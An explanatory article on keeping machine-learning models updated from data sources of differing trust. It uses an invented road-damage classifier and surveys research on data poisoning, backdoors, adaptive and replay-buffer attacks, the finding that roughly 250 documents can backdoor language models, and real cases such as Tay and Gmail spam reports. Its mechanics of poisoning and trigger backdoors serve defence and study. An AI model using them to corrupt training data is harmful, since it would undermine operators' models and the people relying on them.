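# Updating machine-learning models in the field from data sources of unequal trust

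## What updating a model in the field involves

A machine-learning model is a program whose answers depend on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by running examples with known answers through it and adjusting the parameters until its output matches those answers. Many models never change after release, but some operators keep training theirs on data that comes in while people are using the model. Data that goes into training as it arrives is called a data stream, and updating an existing model with new data, instead of retraining it from the beginning, is called incremental learning.

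An operator who does neither can freeze the model or rebuild it from scratch at intervals. Freezing takes no work, and nobody can corrupt a frozen model through new data, but the model goes out of date. The Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, gives a rule of thumb in its introduction *Learning From Data Streams* that a large language model's picture of the world is out of date after about six months. Rebuilding takes a great deal of computing and requires the old data, which the operator may not have. For example, the institute describes a temperature sensor in a car engine that produces hundreds of readings a second, more than the car can store or go through again. Rebuilding can also be less accurate. As Bifet, Hammer and Schleif (2019) point out in *Recent trends in streaming data analysis, concept drift*, a model fitted in one go to a long stretch of changing data suits an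 average moment of that stretch, while a continually updated one can suit the present.

Two further reasons are practical: some data must stay at the site where people collect it, and some sites have no dependable connection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on the financing of the European Defence Fund* (2021), the yearly plan for the EU's joint military research, offered up to €18.5 million for work on "frugal learning". The term there means a system's ability to learn from its surroundings and its users' corrections, at reasonable cost, without help from expert developers and without getting worse at what it could already do. At present, an army that wants a better model has to give the developer its data, which is a problem when the data is secret. idD Portugal, the Portuguese state's defence-industry company, published a fuller text of the call, which also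 lists poor connectivity and the extensive testing that experts must do each time they adapt a system. The objectives in that text cover military use cases, methods that need less data, robustness and benchmarks. None of them mentions training data that an enemy has altered, which is surprising because an enemy could reach these systems while they learn.

The money went to FaRADAI ("Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence"). According to the European Union's factsheet *FaRADAI* (2022), 35 organisations from 13 countries were to work on it for 42 months under the Greek research centre CERTH, and the Union would cover the whole estimated cost of €18,498,239.16. CNIT's *FARADAI*, a page from an Italian university consortium that takes part, gives the dates as December 2022 to August 2026, about three months longer than planned. Indra's *FaRADAI*, from the Spanish defence company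 in the project, describes work on detecting and tracking objects, spotting anomalies and adapting models to different sensors. Because real military datasets are scarce, Indra also generates synthetic ones. It presents the outcome as a research basis that industry could adopt in future systems. The project is therefore good evidence of demand for models that learn in the field, but it does not yet show that anyone has a dependable one.

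### A road authority and its three sources

An invented civilian example has most of the same problems. A road authority runs a photo classifier, a model that sorts pictures of road surfaces into "damaged" and "sound". Each week the authority receives new labels, meaning photos with an answer attached, from three sources. A source is any person, device, organisation or channel that supplies records and that the operator can rate as a unit.

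| Source | Labels per week | Share of the total | How they arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority's inspectors | 200 | 0.36% | Every working day |
| Contractors' vehicles | 5,000 | 9.06% | In bulk, when a vehicle is back at the depot |
| Public app | 50,000 | 90.58% | Day and night |

The authority holds back a further 2,000 inspector labels and uses them only to test the model. As the table shows, the people whose judgement the authority trusts most supply fewer than four labels in every thousand. If every label counts equally, the app's users therefore determine almost everything the model learns.

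### One step of an update

Nearly all the methods in use build on one rule:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is on a record. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the shift.

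Suppose the road classifier had two parameters, 0.5 and −1.0, where a real one has millions. It gives each photo a crack score c, computes s = 0.5c − 1.0, and converts s into a probability of damage, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). A contractor sends a photo with c = 2 and the label "damaged". Then s = 0 and p = 0.5, so the model is undecided. The usual loss for yes-or-no questions is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer, and its gradient works out as (p − y) × (c, 1), with y = 1 for "damaged" and y = 0 for "sound". For this photo the gradient is (−1.0, −0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is:

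(0.5, −1.0) − 0.1 × (−1.0, −0.5) = (0.6, −0.95)

For the same photo s is now 0.25 and p is 0.56. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58.

If the contractor lies and labels the same cracked road "sound", the gradient becomes (1.0, 0.5), the parameters go to (0.4, −1.05), and the probability of damage drops to 0.44. The false label moves the model as far as the true one would have, but in the opposite direction. The formula doesn't take into account who sent the record, so an operator who wants an inspector's label to count for more than a stranger's must either drop doubtful records before the update or multiply their gradients by a number below one.

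### How often to update

At one extreme, the operator updates the model after every record. In the standard form described by Bifet and colleagues, a program computes the new model from the previous model and the latest record, or a small window of recent ones, and need not keep the rest. AI4EOSC's *Incremental (online) Learning*, documentation from a European project that supplies AI tools to scientists, contains an example with monthly counts of airline passengers. The program predicts each month's count, then updates the model with the actual count, and keeps a running average of its errors over twelve months. Each record is used to test the model before it is used for training, but the test is reliable only if the recorded count is correct. With labels from a public app, the same procedure would measure the model's errors against what users had reported, even if those reports were wrong.

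Small-batch updating averages the gradients of several records and takes one step. If a batch holds four near-identical photos of the cracked road, three with the true label and one with the false one, the average gradient is (−0.5, −0.25), and p rises to 0.53. Averaging adds less protection than this result suggests, because the three true labels would also have outweighed the false one over four single steps. The main benefit is that the operator can compare the records with one another before any of them changes the model.

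Periodic updating lengthens that pause to a day, a week or a month. AI4EOSC considers it sufficient in most cases that involve deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Its sample program runs every hour. It loads the saved model, makes five training passes over the new images, saves the result over the old file, and only then prints the accuracy. This is harmless in a tutorial, but in the field a model trained on an hour of bad data would overwrite a good one before anyone had seen its accuracy.

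Some companies update commercial models within hours of collecting users' feedback, and much research on data streams assumes that old records may not be stored. Few operators face this constraint. A road authority, for example, can keep its photos, and cracks grow slowly, so a weekly update with a check before release suits it far better than an update after every upload.

### Four difficulties in the data

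The data arrives over time, so after the third week the authority must release an update without having seen the fourth week's data. In ordinary training, developers first try out the learning rate and the size of the model on the full dataset. Bifet and colleagues note that developers can't do this with a stream, so these settings also have to change as the data comes in.

The data also arrives intermittently. If snow keeps the contractors' vehicles away from the depot for three weeks, 15,000 labels arrive in one evening, and some of them show potholes that a crew has since filled. An operator who measures change by upload date will see a false jump in damage.

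The sources differ in format and in population, meaning the roads and conditions their records cover. Inspectors might grade a surface from one to five, while the app offers two buttons. Contractors photograph trunk roads through a windscreen, whereas app users photograph their own street, usually because something is wrong with it, so their pictures rarely show sound surfaces. Bifet and colleagues add that sources can differ in how fast they deliver data, how noisy the data is and how much information it carries.

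The sources also differ in trust. A contractor who repaired a road, for example, has a reason to call it sound. A table that converts five grades into two answers resolves the difference in format but not this problem. A source's trust level is the degree to which its data may influence the model. The operator decides it separately, either fixing it by rule or estimating it from evidence.

### Bad records that look alike

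Suppose the app delivers 300 photos from a single district in one week, all labelled "sound", and the model classifies nearly all of them as "damaged". A new version of the app may be blurring the pictures, making the images useless even though the users' labels are right. People may be photographing cobbled footpaths, which are sound but irrelevant to the job. A haulage firm may have organised the reports to keep a repair crew off its route. Or the authority may have just resurfaced the district with a coarse, dark material that the model mistakes for damage.

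These are, in order, low quality, irrelevance, hostility and a real change in the world. The authority should repair the app in the first case, leave out the photos in the second, and block the senders and check what else they sent in the third. Only the fourth, the resurfaced district, should change the model. Yet the simplest statistic, the rate at which new labels contradict the model, is the same in all four cases. *Robust AI*, a chapter of the textbook MLSysBook, similarly distinguishes hardware and software faults, malicious inputs and shifts in the environment. Bifet and colleagues call the question of which changes to learn and which to ignore "essentially ill-posed", meaning that the data alone does not determine the answer.

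Hostile sources need their own category because an attacker can concentrate false labels on one kind of input. If honest labellers get one label in ten wrong at random, the false gradients cancel part of the true ones. On photos where the model is undecided, the average step shrinks by a fifth (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8) but still points in the right direction. An attacker with the same number of false labels can put them all on the tenth of the photos that show, for example, concrete joints. Every label on those photos is then false, so the model learns the reverse of the truth about them, although the overall error rate is still ten per cent.

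### Poisoning, drift and forgetting

Data poisoning is the deliberate adding or changing of training data in order to change the model's behaviour. It can have three aims:

- An availability attack makes the model worse in general. Someone floods the app with random labels until the authority can no longer use the classifier.
- A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs while general accuracy stays normal. A contractor gets his own type of repair patch classified as sound, whatever its state.
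- A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern of the attacker's choosing. Photos with a small yellow paint mark come out as "sound", and all others come out as before.

The locked test set defends fairly well against the first of these but poorly against the others. An accuracy of 90 per cent on 2,000 photos has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points. If three of those photos show the contractor's patches, getting all three wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.15 points, which is too little to notice. No test photo contains the yellow mark, so the backdoor does not affect the score. TNO's *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (2024), a white paper from a Dutch research organisation that also belongs to the FaRADAI consortium, uses "backdoor" differently, to mean an attack separate from poisoning in which someone adds code to the model. The backdoors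 that concern an operator who trains on outside data need no access to the code, because the model learns them from the records.

Concept drift is a genuine change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Bifet and colleagues define it as a difference between the probability distributions behind the data stream at two points in time, and separate two forms. In virtual drift, only the inputs change. For example, winter brings wet, dark photos, but the correct answer for a given photo stays the same. In real drift, the correct answers change, as when the authority tightens its standard and a hairline crack that counted as sound in May counts as damage in June. Either form can come suddenly or gradually, and some drift recurs, as winter does. Poisoned labels look much like real drift, because in both cases familiar photos start to arrive with new answers.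 Drift detectors, which are programs that raise an alarm when a stream's statistics shift, can go off for either.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new data, and it can happen without an attacker. Before the truthful update in the example above, a photo of an undamaged road in a tree's shadow, with c = 1.6, had s = −0.2 and a damage probability of 0.45, so the model correctly classified the road as undamaged. With the new parameters, s is 0.01 and the probability is just over 0.50, so the model wrongly classifies the road as damaged. A truthful label for one photo caused an error on another because both answers depend on the same parameters. Over thousands of steps on summer photos, a model can lose most of what it had learned about winter unless the operator mixes in stored old examples or limits how far the parameters move.

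To guard against all of these, the operator needs a reference set, a small body of data that it has verified and can compare other data with. The road authority can build one from its inspectors' 200 weekly labels. It should not use the 2,000 locked labels, since tuning a filter on the test photos would inflate the model's test score. The reference set also becomes outdated as the roads change, so the inspectors have to spend some of their time renewing it.

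### The order of the work

The authority takes the first two steps below before its first update, and again whenever a source changes. It takes the remaining steps for every update. A company that updates a language model follows much the same steps, with users' ratings and corrections in place of road labels.

1. Find out who can alter the data from each source, and how much damage they could do.
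2. Decide how far to trust each source.
3. Screen the new records before training on them.
4. Where the new data differs from the old, work out whether the roads have changed or someone is tampering.
5. Choose how the model takes in what remains, so that it learns the new without losing the old.
6. If the contractors' vehicles train on board and send in parameter changes instead of photos, combine those changes so that a few bad ones have little effect.
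7. Calculate how far an attacker could still move the model.
8. Test the result on the locked labels, release it, monitor it, and keep an earlier version ready to restore.

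## Find out who can alter the data and how much damage they can do

A threat model is a written account of who might tamper with a system, what they could change and how much they would know. The road authority needs one before it pays for any defence, because a filter that stops a few bored app users may do nothing to stop a contractor who sends photos every week for years.

The same questions apply to each source. Who can add records, alter photos, change labels or hold records back? How many records could they affect in a week, and for how many weeks? What can they find out about the model in the meantime? Holding records back is easy to overlook. If a contractor leaves the photos of a failing repair on the vehicle, a filter has no false record to catch, but the model learns too little about that kind of failure.

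Suppose the authority has eight inspectors and ten contracting firms of about equal size, and its staff think a determined group could run 500 app accounts that each send five reports a week. The threat model might then look like this:

| Where the data can be altered | Who might do it | What they could do | Most records in a week | For how long | What they can see of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
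| Inspectors | One dishonest inspector, or a thief with an inspector's login | Add, mislabel or leave out photos | 25 (0.05% of all labels) | Possibly years, since few people check inspectors | Its answers on any photo |
| Contractors' vehicles | One firm | Add, alter, mislabel or hold back photos | 500 (0.9%), or several weeks' worth in one evening | The length of the contract | Its answers on the firm's own roads |
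| Public app | A group with 500 accounts | Add and mislabel photos, but not touch other people's | 2,500 (4.5%) | Until staff block the accounts | The answer that the app displays after each report |
| The authority's own storage | An employee or intruder with access to the database | Change, relabel or delete anything, and choose which old photos the model trains on again | All 55,200, plus the archive | Until someone notices | Everything |

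The storage needs a row because every source's records pass through it, even though it is not a source itself. Each percentage is a contamination rate, ε, which is the share of training influence that an attacker controls. This equals the share of labels they control only if every label has equal weight.

An overall rate can be misleading. Suppose only 600 of the week's photos show one firm's type of repair patch, and the firm took 500 of them. It controls 0.9% of all labels but 83% of the labels on its own patches, which are the only ones it has a reason to falsify. The authority should therefore work out the rate for each kind of photo that somebody could profit from mislabelling, as well as for the whole week.

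### What an attacker gains by watching the model

An adaptive attacker can watch the model change and choose each false record accordingly, whereas someone who poisons a fixed dataset has to choose them all before training starts. In the road classifier's gradient formula, the step for a "sound" label is proportional to p, the probability of damage that the model currently gives the photo. A false "sound" label therefore moves the model nine times as far when p is 0.9 as when p is 0.1. If someone sends 2,500 false labels without checking the model, many will have little effect because earlier ones have already lowered p. An adaptive attacker can submit a test photo, read the answer in the app, and wait until honest labels have raised p again before sending more.

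Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied a related advantage, which is knowing the order of the records. In their formulation a stream has T records, the attacker may alter at most K of them, w_t stands for the model's parameters after t records, and f(w) measures the harm, for example the error rate. They distinguish two settings:

- Semi-online: people use only the final model, so the attacker maximises f(w_T).
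- Fully-online: people use the model while it learns, so the attacker maximises f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T).

Wang and Chaudhuri assume that the attacker knows the entire data stream in advance, as well as the training method and any defences. They justify this by arguing that attackers can often work out a system's settings, so secrecy is a poor defence. The learner restricts every input value to a fixed range to limit the damage that one extreme record can do.

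Wang and Chaudhuri tested simple linear classifiers on streams of 400 records from four datasets: artificial points, handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, and spam. Without an attack, each classifier was more than 90% accurate. The best attacks that used the order of the stream did more harm than flipping labels or using a method designed for fixed datasets, although none was very effective on the artificial points. The semi-online setting was easier to attack, which they suspect is because a single final model can depend heavily on a few records.

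The authority's weekly release is a small semi-online problem, since only the model released on Friday matters to the repair crews. If the authority trains on the week's photos in order of arrival, whoever uploads on Thursday night has an advantage. Shuffling the photos before training removes that advantage and takes almost no extra work.

### An attacker who has to guess the future

No real attacker knows next month's photos. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much that ignorance costs. They treated the attack as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a changing system at the lowest total cost. At each step a genuine record z_t arrives, the attacker replaces it with a_t, and the model updates on the replacement. The attacker tries to minimise the expected value of

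total cost = sum over t of γ^t × [λ × distance of the model from the attacker's goal + size of the change from z_t to a_t]

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the effort, and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later steps count less. The attacker can't see future records, so it estimates them from the records so far. It plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first, and plans again with the newest record included. Engineers use the same procedure, called model predictive control, in cars and oil refineries.

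The clearest test attacked a program that sorts numbers into two groups and tracks the centre of each. The true centres were −1 and +1, the program's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, an attacker that did nothing incurred a total penalty of 3,643. One that minimised only the current step's penalty reduced the total to 3,372. One that planned ahead reduced it to 1,265, and one that knew the whole future reduced it to 1,256. The planner made large, heavily penalised changes early on to push the centres to where it wanted them, and then needed only small changes to hold them there.

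Ten tests on real datasets gave similar results. The planner did as well as the attacker with perfect foresight in all seven tests where it planned 80 steps ahead, but did worse in the three where it planned only 20 steps ahead. An operator should therefore expect the heaviest tampering at the start of such an attack, and a quiet period afterwards is not evidence that the attacker has left.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker's cost rises when the attacker has to estimate the probabilities of the records. The extra cost is at most γCd/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest possible cost of one step and d is the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, the limit is 9,900 × C × d. But the total cost can never exceed C/(1 − γ), which is 100C, so the limit is useful only if d is below about 0.01. Even with just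 100 different possible records, their formula requires about 1.4 million observations to guarantee a d that small with 95% confidence. In the real-data experiments, the attacker had 1,000 observations beforehand. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem that an attacker doesn't need to see future data.

### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) let the attacker change labels instead of inputs. They used a teacher-student model, in which a fixed teacher produces the true labels and a student learns from them. The attacker shifts each label towards a chosen target before it reaches the student. A number C sets the penalty for altering labels.

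The problem has an exact solution for a linear student that learns from very large batches. In the long run, the student settles a fraction d = 1/(1 + C) of the way from the teacher to the attacker's model. If the attacker wants the opposite of every true answer, the student's parameters equal the teacher's multiplied by (1 − 2d). This factor is positive as long as d is below one half, so every answer is still correct. Once d passes one half, the factor is negative and every answer is wrong. Accuracy therefore drops abruptly from 100% to zero as C falls below 1.

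This is a problem for an operator who monitors only accuracy. In the same equation, however, the student's scores shrink steadily towards zero before the collapse, so a fall in the model's confidence on the reference set could give an earlier warning. Beyond this simplest case, Margiotta and colleagues also found sharp falls in accuracy with image classifiers on real pictures, including two large networks in which only the last layer kept learning.

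Smaller batches let the attacker do more damage when the same shift had to be applied to a whole batch. At C = 1, the long-run value of d is 0.75 for single records, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. However, an attacker who can tailor the change to each record reaches 0.75 whatever the batch size, so large batches do not protect against someone who can edit the database.

Clean data helps more. If the attacker reaches only a fraction ρ of each large batch, d falls to 1/(1 + C/ρ). For the app group, with 4.5% of the labels, altering labels would have to be about 22 times easier to reach the point of collapse than for an attacker who reaches every label. Even this is too pessimistic for yes-or-no labels, because the equations let the attacker overshoot with extreme values, while a road label has only one wrong value. In the linear model, a group that flips an evenly spread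 4.5% of the labels moves the student only 4.5% of the way to the group's target. But the contractor supplies 83% of the labels on its own patches, which is well past one half.

Short-sighted attacks did poorly in the 2019 study and nearly as well as attacks with perfect foresight in the 2023 study, but the two studies tested different attackers. The 2023 attacker looks only one step ahead but multiplies the effect on that step by a large weight, about 50 in the linear experiments, because a change to the model persists. The 2019 attacker had no such weight. So an attacker doesn't need an elaborate planner, provided it knows roughly how long such changes last.

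Neither study included a filter or any other defence against the tampering. Both assumed that the distribution of honest data stayed the same over time and that the attacker could intercept other people's records. In the threat table, someone with access to the storage can do this. An app user can only add records, and working out how far a given number of added records could move the model needs a separate calculation.

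### How much damage experimenters have caused

The best-known early measurement comes from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that learns from the words in a user's mail. They sent it spam stuffed with ordinary words, which the filter learned to treat as signs of spam when it trained on these messages. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A narrower attack, meant to block one particular message, succeeded 60% of the time when the attacker could guess 30% of its words. Checking the labels would not have helped, because the attack messages really were spam and were labeled correctly.

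Later work turned to continual learners, models meant to learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) tested whether poison in a new task's data could make a model forget an old task. Liu and Ditzler trained models on five tasks in a row, poisoned the data for the fourth and fifth, and then measured accuracy on the first. In one attack, the poison was old examples with false labels. In the other, also called PACOL, they left the labels unchanged and made small, calculated changes to the new images.

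On rotated handwritten digits, a model that rehearsed artificial copies of its old data scored 93% on the first task when nobody attacked it. With 1% of falsely labelled old examples, the score fell to 50%, and with 5% it fell to 17%. At those rates, the subtler attack reduced it only to 87% and 83%, even though the attacker knew the model fully. Accuracy on the fifth task stayed at about 94% or higher, so an operator who tested the model only on the newest material would have missed the damage. Both attacks did much less harm on small colour photographs, where 1% of either kind of poison lowered the first task's score from 78% to 77%.

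The weaker attack was much harder to find. In a test on two of the digits, a simple distance filter at its strictest setting caught 98% of the falsely labelled examples but only 8% of the altered images. The most damaging records are therefore not necessarily the authority's biggest worry, since some of them are easy to remove.

#### Tampering with the rehearsal

Many continual learners keep a replay buffer, a store of old examples that they mix into new training to prevent forgetting. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes an insider who controls only which stored examples the model replays and can't change any photo, label or parameter. To pass an audit, the insider must also keep the number of replayed examples the same and the mix of classes close to normal.

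Within those limits, the insider shifts the rehearsal towards the classes that do the most harm, which it judges mainly by how badly the model has been doing on them. The experiments covered four sets of photographs and four replay methods, with each run repeated five times. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for the plainest method, experience replay, and for ER-ACE, a variant that was the most accurate on all four sets when there was no attack. The figures are for the stealthier of two versions of the attack.

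| Photographs | Experience replay, no attack | Attacked | ER-ACE, no attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 50.4 | 29.3 | 65.2 | 34.2 |
| CORe50 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 68.7 | 36.0 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 35.2 | 20.3 | 44.2 | 23.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0 | 8.2 | 23.5 | 13.1 |

The attack removed between about 40% and 50% of the accuracy in every case, but the shift between classes may not have been responsible. In the experience-replay runs on CIFAR-10, 95% of the attacked batches used no more than a twentieth of the change that the audit allowed. With 50 rehearsed examples from ten equally common classes, that is about one example swapped per batch, which seems too little to reduce accuracy by 21 percentage points. The insider also chooses which examples to rehearse within each class, and the audit only counts how many come from each class. If that choice caused much of the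 loss, the authority should log each rehearsed photo and check that the selection looks random.

#### Blocking what the model has yet to learn

Most attacks on continual learners make them forget, but the attack in *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) tries to stop them from learning something new. An attacker who knows that a new type of road surface is coming next month could, in principle, poison this month's photos so that the model fails to learn it. The term "catastrophic learning" covers cases in which the model also forgets old material.

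They report 4,480 simulations, although the rows of their table add up to 4,500. Half were runs without an attack, for comparison. They trained each of three continual learners on ten classes of images, one class at a time, and tried six attacks. Two were crude, either giving one class's examples another class's label or replacing one class's images with another's. The other four made small, calculated changes to the images.

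Swapping labels lowered accuracy on the attacked class by up to 62 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 40 on colour photographs. Swapping images lowered it by up to 60 points on the digits, and did the most harm when the attacked class came first and the target class came last. In both cases the attacker replaced all the training data for one class, which is far more than any outside source in the threat table could replace.

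The subtle attacks had more mixed results. Altering fewer than half of the 5,000 images of the class that the model was supposed to learn cut accuracy on that class almost to zero. When the attacker altered only the preceding class, the effects on the next one were small and inconsistent, and one learner, iCaRL, did better in five of eight cases under one of these attacks. So the experiments show that poisoning can block later learning, but the strong evidence comes from crude attacks that a basic check of the labels or images should reveal.

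### When clean data washes the poison out

A model that keeps learning from honest records may recover from poisoning by itself, at a speed that depends on the learning rate. In a model with one parameter w that moves towards the value x of each record, the update is new w = w − η(w − x), where η is the learning rate. A record has weight η when it arrives, and every later record multiplies that weight by (1 − η). If η stays at 0.1, the weight falls to about a tenth of its initial value after 22 more records. An attacker then has to send poisoned records just before the release or keep sending them.

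Developers often reduce the learning rate as training goes on, so that the model settles. If the rate for record number t is 0.25/t, the tenth of 400 records has about 16 times the weight of the last one. Poisoned early records then do permanent damage, because later records have too little weight to correct it.

When Wang and Chaudhuri computed attacks on the final model, the attacks were concentrated at the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly. If the rate fell rapidly, the attacks were concentrated at the beginning and did more damage. When the attacker wanted to harm the model throughout the stream, early records were usually the best target whatever the learning rate. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest releasing an average of many recent versions of the model, so that no released version depends heavily on a few records, but they did not test this.

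Backdoors behave differently, as the yellow paint mark from the road example shows. If the classifier has a third parameter for the mark, with an input of 1 when the mark is in the photo and 0 when it isn't, the gradient for that parameter is (p − y) times the input. The gradient is zero for every photo without a mark, so no number of clean photos will change the parameter. Some training methods also shrink all parameters slightly at each step, but at one part in ten thousand per step it takes about 6,900 steps to halve the backdoor's strength. In a real network many inputs share parameters, so ordinary training can weaken a backdoor faster. The quickest way to remove the backdoor is to train on correctly labelled photos that contain the mark, but the authority would first have to know which mark to look for.

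Some experimental evidence supports this. Sharshar and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Guo and others of two backdoors that persist while a model learns further tasks. For the first, the attacker needs access to every task's data. For the second, the attacker needs only one task's data, and the backdoor stays inactive until the model encounters a class the attacker has chosen. With about 4% of the data poisoned, both reportedly kept working while accuracy on clean inputs hardly fell. The summary may contain other errors, since it wrongly describes PACOL as a backdoor attack.

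A replay buffer can make the damage from poisoned records last longer, because the model keeps training on them along with everything else in the buffer. The authority should therefore delay adding app photos to its buffer until someone has had time to check them.

### About 250 documents

Collecting more honest data makes an attack harder if the attacker needs to control a fixed share of the dataset, but not if a fixed number of records is enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions found that, for one simple backdoor, success depended on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the data.

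Experimenters trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

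The reason is probably similar to the one for the yellow mark. Clean documents don't contain the phrase, so adding more of them does little to change what the model learned about it. A low contamination rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The app group in the threat table could send 250 photos in a day, although nobody has shown that 250 would be enough to backdoor a road classifier.

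The study leaves several questions open. Gibberish is easy to teach and notice, and a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training may need far more examples. The largest model tested was small compared with leading commercial systems. The study also doesn't show that such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. The experimenters put the documents into the training data themselves, but a real attacker has to get them past the developer's selection and filtering, which may well be the harder part.

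### Are these attackers realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had given attackers too much power in studies of federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send model updates for a server to combine. Many earlier experiments had let the attacker control a fifth or more of the devices. In a commercial system with a billion phones, controlling even one in a thousand means taking over a million phones and keeping them running. The paper considered about that share a realistic upper limit for attackers who poison data on the devices. With so few devices compromised, simple defences with little overhead kept accuracy close to normal, even against new attacks designed for the study.

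Their argument is persuasive for the systems it describes, and it counts against several of the results above, which involve attacks by insiders rather than members of the public. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker intercept the stream, as did Margiotta and colleagues, and Kluss and Bunzel's exchanges replaced a class's entire training data.

But the road authority can't rely on this argument, for two reasons. First, the argument concerns availability attacks, and the authority has more to fear from a contractor who wants to protect one type of patch. Second, it depends on a huge number of participants. If there are ten contracting firms, one dishonest firm makes up 10% of that source and doesn't have to hack anything. The app has many more participants, but setting up 500 accounts is far easier than taking over 500 phones, unless the authority makes registration difficult.

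Documented attacks on working systems could settle how common such attackers are, but there are very few. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Tay is a doubtful example of data poisoning, though people often cite it as one. Some of the worst messages came from users who told the bot to repeat their words, which requires no learning, and Microsoft did not publish a technical account that would distinguish repeated messages from learned ones.

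Gmail's spam filter, a clearer case, learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that groups of spammers regularly reported large amounts of their own spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers used only the ordinary reporting button, which is also all that the app group in the threat table would have. Attackers could abuse users' votes on a chatbot's answers in a similar way.

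Neither account gives the number of false records, their share of the training data, the accuracy lost or the time needed for repair. Companies have little reason to publish such figures, and a successful targeted attack may never be discovered, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. The authority also can't base the numbers in its threat model on other organizations' experience and has to get them from its own contracts, account registrations and access logs.

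## Decide how far to trust each source

An operator can set a source's trust level in advance, based on what it knows about the people and equipment behind the data, or estimate it from the records the source sends. Either way, trust is different from accuracy. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) gives the example of a company's past hiring decisions. The records may be accurate, but a company that wants to change how it hires has good reason to give them little influence over a new model. The road authority has the same problem with labels that its inspectors assigned correctly under an old standard.

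### What identity and provenance can establish

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way. The authority could require every contractor's camera to sign its files. The camera computes a short fingerprint of the photo, the label, the time and the location, and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. The authority checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even a single pixel. Each system that later stores, resizes or relabels the photo adds its own signed entry to the record, which creates a chain of custody.

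| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Which account sent the record | Who was using the account, or how many accounts that person has |
| Signed file | Which device's key signed it, and that nobody has altered it since | That the photo shows the stated road, or that the label is right |
| Chain of custody | Who changed the record at each logged step | What happened before the first entry or outside the log |
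| Contract or staff post | Who has to answer for false data | Whether that person is honest this week |

Signatures would expose the kind of interception that both Zhang and colleagues and Margiotta and colleagues assumed in their attacks, unless the attacker has the key. They do little against a dishonest contractor, who can sign a false label with a genuine key. The contractor could also resend last year's photo of a sound surface, so each signed file needs a serial number that the authority accepts only once.

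Some methods use provenance to calculate a trust score. In *Trust Assessment on Streaming Data*, Peng, Sellami and Boucelma describe a family of these methods in which a record gains trust when similar records arrive by different routes, and a provider's reputation rises as its data gains trust. They didn't use this approach in their own smart-home system because each sensor's readings reach the gateway by only one route. The contractors' photos have the same limitation because they all go from the vehicle to the depot and then to the authority.

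Identity and provenance are therefore most useful for limiting how much a source can influence training. The authority might, for example, cap the app at a fifth of the total influence, however reliable its labels appear, so that an attacker can't exceed the cap by sending convincing data.

### Comparing each source with verified data

With a reference set, the authority can also estimate trust from the records. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, do this by measuring each source's discrepancy from the reference set, which is the largest difference in average loss that any model of the chosen class shows between the two datasets:

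dᵢ = maximum over all models h of |average loss of h on source i − average loss of h on the reference set|

If every candidate model does equally well on both datasets, training on one is about as good as training on the other. If some model does well on one and badly on the other, training on the less trusted source could produce a model that does badly on the trusted data.

For yes-or-no labels, the operator can estimate the discrepancy by training one extra classifier. The operator flips every label from the source, then trains the classifier on the flipped data and the reference set together, giving each dataset equal total weight. A classifier that does well on this mixture gets the source's original labels wrong and the reference labels right, and the gap between those two error rates is the estimate. If its error rate is 30% on the flipped labels and 50% on the reference set, the discrepancy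 is 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2.

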